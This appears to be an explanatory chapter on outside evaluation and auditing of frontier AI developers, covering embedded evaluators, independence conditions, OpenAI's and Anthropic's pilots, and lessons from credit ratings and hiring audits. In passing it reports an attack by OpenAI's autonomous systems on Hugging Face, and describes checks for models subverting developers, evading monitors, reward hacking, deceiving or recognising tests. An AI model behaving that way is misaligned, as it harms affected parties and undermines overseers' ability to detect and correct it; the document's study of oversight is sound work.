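A *third-party evaluation* is a test by an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer. Most have examined models before release through an external interface. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like that of staff. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedding gives reviewers deeper access under tighter security and lets them examine risks that depend on how a company uses its models internally.

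### Testing, auditing and checking the measure

People use "outside review" for three different jobs. In the manipulation trial they would look like this:

| Job | Question | In the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | How does the model behave? | Run it on new volunteers and count how many invest |
| Auditing a company's claims | Did the company do what it reports, and do its practices meet stated criteria? | Check that 600 people took part and that staff fixed the cut-off beforehand |
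| Reviewing the measure | Do the scores support the company's interpretation? | Ask whether a 20-minute chat can capture manipulation, and whether 10 points is a sensible cut-off |

A company could pass an honest test and audit even if the instrument used misses most manipulation, because neither the tester nor the auditor has to examine what the score means.

Most current outside review is testing or auditing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's model evaluations separately from its reviews of developers' risk assessments. It also notes whether the company took part. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in partnership with OpenAI, but evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and supply extra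 expertise. It describes them as a complement to the company's own risk assessments.

Reviews of the measure itself are rarer. OpenAI counts methodology reviews as a form of outside assessment. In 2025, for example, METR reviewed how OpenAI had estimated how dangerous its downloadable model gpt-oss would be if someone retrained it to do harm. Such a review can show that a method was wrong even if the company followed it.

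### The parts of independence

A reviewer can be independent in one way and dependent in another, so it helps to check the parts separately:

- **Selection and pay:** who chose the reviewer, who pays, and what other business the two do together
- **Access:** which models, records and staff the reviewer could see, and what the company refused
- **Publication:** who can cut or delay the report, and on what grounds
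- **Protection:** what the company can do to a reviewer whose findings it dislikes
- **Response:** who must answer the findings, and by when

Some of the best evidence on selection and pay comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, but 59% did, and many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a common pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the plants cut their pollution.

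The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered. It also relied on a second team being able to go back to the chimney and measure the same pollutant. AI reviewers mostly lack a comparable check. For example, two tests of a model's deceptiveness may disagree without either being clearly wrong.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer. If it works on unreleased models, it needs the developer's permission to continue, and a critical report could mean it isn't invited back. It would then lose the access that makes its work valuable to funders and the public.

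Employees inside the company also need protection. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His dismissal may have been unrelated to that work, but employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an evaluator which records to ask for.

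### What evaluators ask for

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make a payment depend on the findings.
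2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect specified interests, such as security and privacy, and within a time limit.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
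5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The Forum had already written a standard, AEF-1, that defines minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Early adopters include METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. If evaluators report their terms against the same standard, readers can see which worked under tighter restrictions.

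These five conditions cover selection, access, publication and protection, but none requires a company to respond to the evaluators' findings. Several signatories run organisations that would carry out the evaluations, so they have an interest in the proposal, but they also know from experience which restrictions hinder evaluations.

### A plan for formal audits

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a larger system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to non-public information, such as model internals, decision records and staff interviews. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

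The audit would cover the whole company because testing a single model can miss important risks. For example, a model can do harm inside the company without ever being released to the public, and a well-behaved model is dangerous if thieves can copy it and remove its safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
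|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and speak mainly about a particular system | Matches the best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
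| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe how closely the auditors examined the company, so a company could undergo an AAL-2 audit and do badly. "Audited to AAL-2" would therefore be a poor safety claim without the auditors' conclusion.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Waiting periods make it harder for auditors to hire people who can test the newest models, because much of that expertise is inside the companies that build them.

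Auditors under this plan would choose their own metrics and guard against tests that don't measure what they should. Without that power, an audit mainly checks whether a company followed its own rules. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, an auditor limited to the company's rules could confirm that staff had calculated the uplift correctly and followed the policy, but would have no reason to ask why the cut-off was 2.8.

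### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced in September that it would embed evaluators, and the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say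 publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

These publication terms are better than those of some earlier work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information could appear. For the November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, the company could redact anything non-public. METR could still disclose how much of its best evidence Anthropic had removed, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, but readers have to take METR's word for much of what supports its conclusions. The narrower categories will help only if Anthropic doesn't interpret "model architecture" broadly enough to cover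 the same material.

Сизов reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks. The two are more alike in their working setup, such as desks and laptops, than in their powers. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while bank examiners work for public agencies that can demand records by law and order a bank to change its conduct.

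Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, but Accenture appears to fail the Forum's condition that an evaluator should do no other significant business with the company it evaluates. In December 2025, the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture may still produce good tests, and its knowledge of how businesses use AI is relevant.

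### OpenAI's four reviewers

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations and set out protocols for scoping the work, secure on-site access, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the descriptions of the work.

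| Organisation | What it will do | Kind of job |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts | Auditing claims |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), including failures its own tests missed | Testing a model |
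| Transluce | Review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Reviewing the measure |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Testing and debugging a model |

Goodfire's work is useful, but its main readers are OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz reasonably describes it as resembling contract work. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns more, within the chosen training run and the agreed access.

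The published terms for Apollo and Transluce are narrower than Anthropic's terms for METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six researchers | Six people for four months | OpenAI-approved staff for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of internal risk teams | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
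| What the company can remove | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| What the reviewer can say about it | Whether the redactions are justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

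Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't "employee-like". Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is a sensible precaution but could also let OpenAI exclude a critic. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI granted and refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

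Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against rumours, since an employee may be wrong about another team's work. It also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm a statement that is true but embarrassing, though Apollo can then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

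According to NPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

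In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

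A review that finds no problems is weak evidence if it covers only a small part of a model's training. Suppose there is a 10% chance that OpenAI's training encouraged subversion somewhere, and that the evidence would appear in only one of ten equally likely parts of training. If Apollo examines one part flawlessly and finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 9%. A headline saying that outside evaluators found no subversion would therefore be badly misleading.

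Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says an essential part of the pilot is OpenAI's agreement that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo seems to have been right to insist on this. The public learned of the dispute within three weeks of the announcement, instead of reading months later about a clean result from an assessment of unknown scope.

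### The review that comes closest to validation

Transluce's pilot is the clearest attempt in these agreements to check the measures themselves. Transluce's staff will examine the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can run some of their own tests on the same models. They could therefore check whether two tests of deception agree, as Desai and colleagues did for public benchmarks.

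The small number of models limits that comparison. Desai and colleagues had 53 models, so they could distinguish a correlation of about 0.27 between two tests from chance. With five models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.88. Transluce could partly avoid this problem by comparing individual transcripts. For example, its staff could label several hundred transcripts as deceptive or not without seeing OpenAI's verdicts, then count how often their labels match those verdicts and read the transcripts where they differ.

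The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and a test that works on a released model may fail on a more capable one that recognises the test. Transluce could tell the board committee about such a failure but not the public.

GovAI recommends continuous assessments of how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, how it limits what they can do, and how well its models are aligned, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Transluce and OpenAI's six-week pilot falls well short of that. They intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

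### Deadlines and legal duties

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also made promises to the US government under an accord signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported the first deadlines in early December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

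The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The deadlines also allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would need to check, so the first reports may describe plans more than compliance. Under the commitment as published, each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 has no such requirement. Unlike a pledge, a legal duty stops a company from cancelling the audit after a bad year, but it doesn't by itself make the auditor independent or its criteria valid.

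Annual audits are also slow compared with AI development. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make some audit conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They suggest deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring in between.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

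Reviewers can be independent and thorough and still have no effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues try to find out from public evidence whether outside evaluations have an effect. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

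The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, many of which required no action. Casper and colleagues kept 211 that were adverse, came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the problem. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86%.

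The count is strict because it requires attribution. Suppose an evaluator shows that a model gives dangerous chemistry advice, and the company adds a filter the next week. Unless the company announces the filter and mentions the evaluator, the finding counts as having no response. Companies may keep quiet because they don't want to help attackers, invite lawsuits or admit that an outsider found the problem first.

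The 86% is therefore the share of significant findings without a *visible* response of this kind, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower. If they had fixed half of the 154 without telling the public or crediting the evaluator, they would have acted on 57% of all 179 findings. To have acted on 90%, they would have needed to fix about 136 of the 154 this way, which seems unlikely but can't be ruled out from the public record.

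The 25 visible responses would overstate evaluators' influence if a company credited an evaluator for a fix it had already planned. They could also understate it, because evaluators report some problems privately before release, and a flaw that a company repairs at that stage may never appear in a public report. Companies also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study came out that November. Whether a response is "proportionate" is partly a matter of judgement. Casper had argued for stronger oversight before this study appeared, having signed the Forum's letter and helped to write the audit proposal.

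Governments did little with the findings either. The Belfer Center study documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action. Policy often moves slowly, so some recent findings may yet have an effect. But evaluators can't count on a regulator to step in when a company doesn't answer.

Even on a generous reading, outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has dealt with a significant problem. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know whether a published flaw is still there, and it can't find out if the company never mentions the fix. The study compares AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up.

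The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. When it sends the Department of Transportation a safety recommendation, the law requires the department to reply in writing within 90 days. The department must say whether it will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give reasons for any refusal. The Board reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

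A similar rule for AI companies would reveal fixes made without announcement and let a company explain why an evaluator was wrong. Some delay is reasonable, since a company may need to close a security hole before anyone describes it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This protects users, but it needs a fixed deadline so that a company can't use it to delay an unwelcome report indefinitely. If the details would help an attacker even after the fix, the company could give them to a government institute and publish only whether it had repaired the problem.

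A company's duty to reply should cover findings about its tests as well as its models. If Transluce concluded that one of OpenAI's deception tests mostly measures something else, OpenAI would need to replace the test, rather than add a filter to the model, and reconsider any decision that relied on the test's scores.

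## Can evaluators and auditors become an authority that nobody checks?

An outside reviewer tests a company's claim that its model is safe. If regulators, customers and journalists accept the reviewer's verdict without asking how the reviewer reached it, they have replaced one unexamined authority with another. Even an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can use a bad test, and people may be slower to question it because it has no obvious reason to mislead them.

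### Checking the paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors can't watch every operation or lecture, so they mostly check whether the organisation has procedures, keeps records and follows its own rules. The organisation then learns to produce records that are easy to audit, whether or not the work improves. Power also noticed that when audits fail, people usually blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits rather than doubt auditing itself.

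An AI audit that checks only whether a company followed its own rules has the same weakness. Power's account is mainly an interpretation of British institutions, and it doesn't show that audits never work. The pollution audits in Gujarat led factories to pollute less, but those auditors measured the factories' chimney emissions.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied the capital that brokers had to hold to the ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies, and many similar rules followed. Investors then had to use the ratings whether or not they trusted them.

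In the same decade the agencies stopped relying on fees from investors and began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

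The agencies had decades of data on ordinary corporate bonds, but much less on the complex mortgage securities that banks sold in the 2000s. Investors and regulators gave the ratings of both the same weight. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage securities every working day, and that it later downgraded 83% of them.

A 2006 law had made the rating agencies register with the SEC but barred the SEC from regulating their methods. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. It also required the SEC to inspect the rating agencies every year and made them publish their track records. Issuers still choose and pay the rating agencies, however. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law required only a study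 of the idea. The three largest rating agencies still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings.

Dodd-Frank also exposed the rating agencies to more lawsuits. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang reported in 2015 that the agencies then rated corporate bonds lower and issued more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. Punishing a reviewer for missing dangers can therefore make it more cautious without making it more accurate. Removing ratings from the rules was probably the better reform, because it limited the damage a bad rating could do. A law that required a particular grade from a particular AI evaluator would repeat the mistake of writing ratings into the rules.

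### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. Auditors compare pass rates across sex and racial groups, as the four-fifths rule does, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audit reports and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two firms could use identical software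 and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The fine can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit might expose an employer to a more expensive discrimination lawsuit.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could locate up to November 2024 and found faults in them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide much of how they examine a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Some auditors used invented applicants whose scores came from a random-number function. Such scores will be roughly equal for every group,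 so an audit based on them can't reveal bias in the tool.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect the results. For example, if 45 of 100 known applicants from a group pass, against 50% of the most successful group, the ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their race, and all of them belonged to the first group and failed, its pass rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 belonged to that group and passed, the ratio would be about 1.27. Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The share was still 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked this information for most applicants,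 and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

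These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts such audits and so has an interest in the subject. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this offers little reassurance because it relied mainly on complaints, and most of the test complaints had not reached it. It agreed to 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare, to search more actively for violations, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified.

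### Do AI evaluators help the companies they test?

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do more harm than good. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely that is. Alfour therefore thinks companies should have to prove their research is safe before they continue. Evaluators test models one at a time while development goes on, which leaves the public to prove that a particular model is dangerous. The evaluators also admit that their tests can't show that a model is safe.

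Alfour adds that evaluators depend on the companies for access, and that insiders say evaluators would lose it if they criticised a company publicly. Staff move between the two, and evaluators advertise the companies as partners. Outsiders may then take an evaluator's silence about extinction as a sign that the danger isn't urgent. Alfour thinks the money and talent would do more good in campaigns for binding rules, because without such rules nobody has to act on a worrying test result.

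Defenders of evaluation reply that such rules are easier to pass once somebody knows how to carry out the tests. A legislature can then make a voluntary practice mandatory. They point out that the US drug regulator did not gain the power to demand proof that medicines work until 1962, after a public scandal and decades of weaker laws. In their view, shared staff are normal where expertise is scarce, as in banking regulation, and critics should object to particular decisions rather than to associations. Alfour answers that associations are still evidence, especially when companies keep so much else private.

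The argument about the burden of proof is about which rule to apply to a test's result. If a weak test finds no sign of a dangerous ability, the company can release the model under the rule "release unless someone shows danger", but not under the rule "hold until the company shows safety". Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 was closer to the stricter rule. Evaluators can avoid making the lenient rule look natural by reporting which dangers their tests could not exclude.

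Alfour's point about regulation is now partly out of date, because Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. But requiring an audit doesn't require anyone to act on its findings, and the Belfer Center found only one case in which an adverse finding led to binding action. Alfour's point about dependence is harder to answer, because defenders can show that an evaluator behaved well in a particular case, but not what it left unsaid to keep its access.

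### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives letter grades to nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute chose seven outside experts to review it. Each expert graded the companies in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six results. It keeps each expert's grades confidential.

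In the July 2026 Index, Anthropic came first with a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeated that grade and the Cs given to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These grades look more precise than the method allows. OpenAI scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the Index gives it a C in the table but a C+ elsewhere in the text. OpenAI had scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), so a fall of 0.03 lowered its grade from C+ to C. Google DeepMind fell more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, and kept its C.

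Such small changes may reflect differences in the grading rather than in the companies. Between the two editions, two experts left the panel, one joined and the institute added two indicators. If four experts graded each area, a B- instead of a C from one of them in a single area would have raised OpenAI's overall score by about 0.03, enough for a C+.

The Index doesn't report how far the experts agreed, and outsiders can't calculate this because the experts' grades are confidential. It also doesn't report any test of whether companies with better grades cause less harm. The institute acknowledges that it has to trust companies' official reports and can't always distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure.

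Disclosure seems to affect the rankings a great deal. In both editions, the five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, though fifth place was very close each time. Meta began answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, and xAI had other problems, including sexual images of real people made with its chatbot Grok. But the survey also gives the experts favourable evidence that they wouldn't otherwise have.

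Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute calls this statement its own, and one of the graders, Stuart Russell, signed it. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with its grader's campaign. The Index also draws on HELM Safety, the leaderboard whose HarmBench score combines results on copyright and chemical weapons.

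The institute does name its experts and publish the evidence they saw, so anyone who doubts the grades can regrade the companies. No law relies on the Index, but its lack of validation would matter much more if a government bought AI only from companies with at least a C.

### Who pays for a benchmark?

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI had hired mathematicians to write the problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had paid for the work, that the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding quiet until o3's announcement, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

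Because the funding was secret, readers thought the test was independent of OpenAI, and some of the mathematicians later said they hadn't known who was paying. One sentence of disclosure would have prevented this. The secrecy isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and o3's score may be legitimate. But Epoch's other work, including its estimates of how quickly training methods improve, also informs debates about regulation, so its reputation matters beyond this one benchmark.

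Branford and Kraft consider the episode part of a larger pattern. Top scores bring prestige, trust and customers, and the well-funded companies most able to get them also have the most reason to influence the tests. They quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the company's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. They also cite an analysis of 20 question-answering tests, several of which asked disproportionately about men and Western places. Poorly paid workers often write or label the questions. Smaller laboratories and less powerful users can lose out even if nobody acts in bad faith, because it is enough for each company to do what its competitors do.

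They go too far when they claim that many prominent benchmarks do nothing but mislead the public and keep outsiders away. A public test can help a small company prove that its model matches a larger rival's. A test with too many questions about Western places may still measure knowledge of those places, though it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of general knowledge.

### Where the checking can stop

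Even if every checker needs a checker, none of them has to be infallible for errors to be found. In New York, employers hired auditors, the city reviewed the audits, and the state Comptroller reviewed the city. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, who answer to neither the city nor the state, supplied the list of companies that the city examined. The city's errors came to light because someone else could see the same documents and had a reason to look for mistakes.

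An endless chain of checkers is necessary only if the last one must be beyond question. In practice, checking can stop when people who would benefit from exposing an error can see the evidence and get a reply. New York met only part of that condition, because the Comptroller could expose the city's errors but couldn't make the city investigate them.

Several evaluators are safer than one, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they share a blind spot that accounts for 20 of those 30 percentage points, all three will miss it at least 20% of the time, and adding more evaluators with the same blind spot won't bring that below 20%. Shared blind spots are a better reason than suspected corruption to worry about evaluators' shared training and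 friendships.

Competition among evaluators can make things worse if the company chooses whose score to publish. If three honest evaluators each score a company with a typical error of 10 points, and it publishes only the best score, it will look about 8 points better than it is, on average. Studies of credit ratings have found that competition can make ratings worse or better. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch gained business, its two larger rivals' ratings became higher and less informative. Issuers pay all three agencies. Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, began to cover the same companies. The AI equivalent of Egan-Jones might be an insurer that has to pay for accidents, or a researcher who earns a reward for each flaw they find.

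Publishing reviewers' disagreements would help readers see whether a verdict depends on one reviewer. The Future of Life Institute could release its experts' grades without names, which would protect the experts from pressure and let outsiders calculate how closely they agreed. But there are so few experts that readers might still recognise some of them from their comments.

In a blind replication, a second team would grade the same evidence without knowing the first team's results. The Index's published evidence makes this fairly easy, although graders would easily guess which company was which. The Comptroller's second look at 32 companies shows that even a simple repeat can reveal a lot. But if both teams rely on the same misleading benchmark, they will agree on the wrong grade.

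Evaluators could also make predictions that others can score, such as the chance that someone will publicly defeat a model's safeguards within three months. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose people defeat the safeguards of three models out of ten in that time. An evaluator who gave every model a 10% chance would score 0.25, and one who gave every model a 40% chance would score 0.22, so the more worried evaluator did slightly better.

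This works for common events but not for catastrophes. If each model had a 1% chance of causing one, there would still be a 37% chance that 100 models caused none. A clean record of that length would barely distinguish an evaluator who had put the risk at 1% from one who had put it at 0.1%. A good record of predicting broken safeguards is some evidence of skill, but the mortgage ratings suggest that this skill may not carry over to a different kind of risk.

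A right of appeal gives someone outside the evaluation the power to demand reasons, but who can appeal affects which mistakes get corrected. Suppose an evaluator makes ten mistakes in companies' favour and ten against them. If only companies can appeal and all their appeals succeed, the ten remaining mistakes will all favour companies. The people a model might harm therefore need a way to appeal as well. New York's Local Law 144, for example, gives job seekers no right to sue and no formal way to contest an employer's decision that its software is exempt.

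Companies could also use appeals to delay bad news, so a warning should stay in force until the appeal is decided. Appeals should go to a court or an agency whose powers a legislature can change, and it should publish the reasons for its decision.

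## When should a measure or threshold be revised or withdrawn?

An appeal can correct one wrong verdict, but a faulty test keeps producing wrong verdicts until somebody changes it. A measure that is never revised also goes out of date, as the EU's compute threshold has. But if a company can rewrite a measure whenever it likes, the measure doesn't constrain it.

### Measures that expire

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), propose that oversight bodies watch their own tests as closely as they watch AI systems. Reviewers would check regularly whether each measure still tracks the ability or risk it stands for, and would look for four signs of trouble:

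- Scores suddenly approach the maximum.
- The best systems' scores bunch together.
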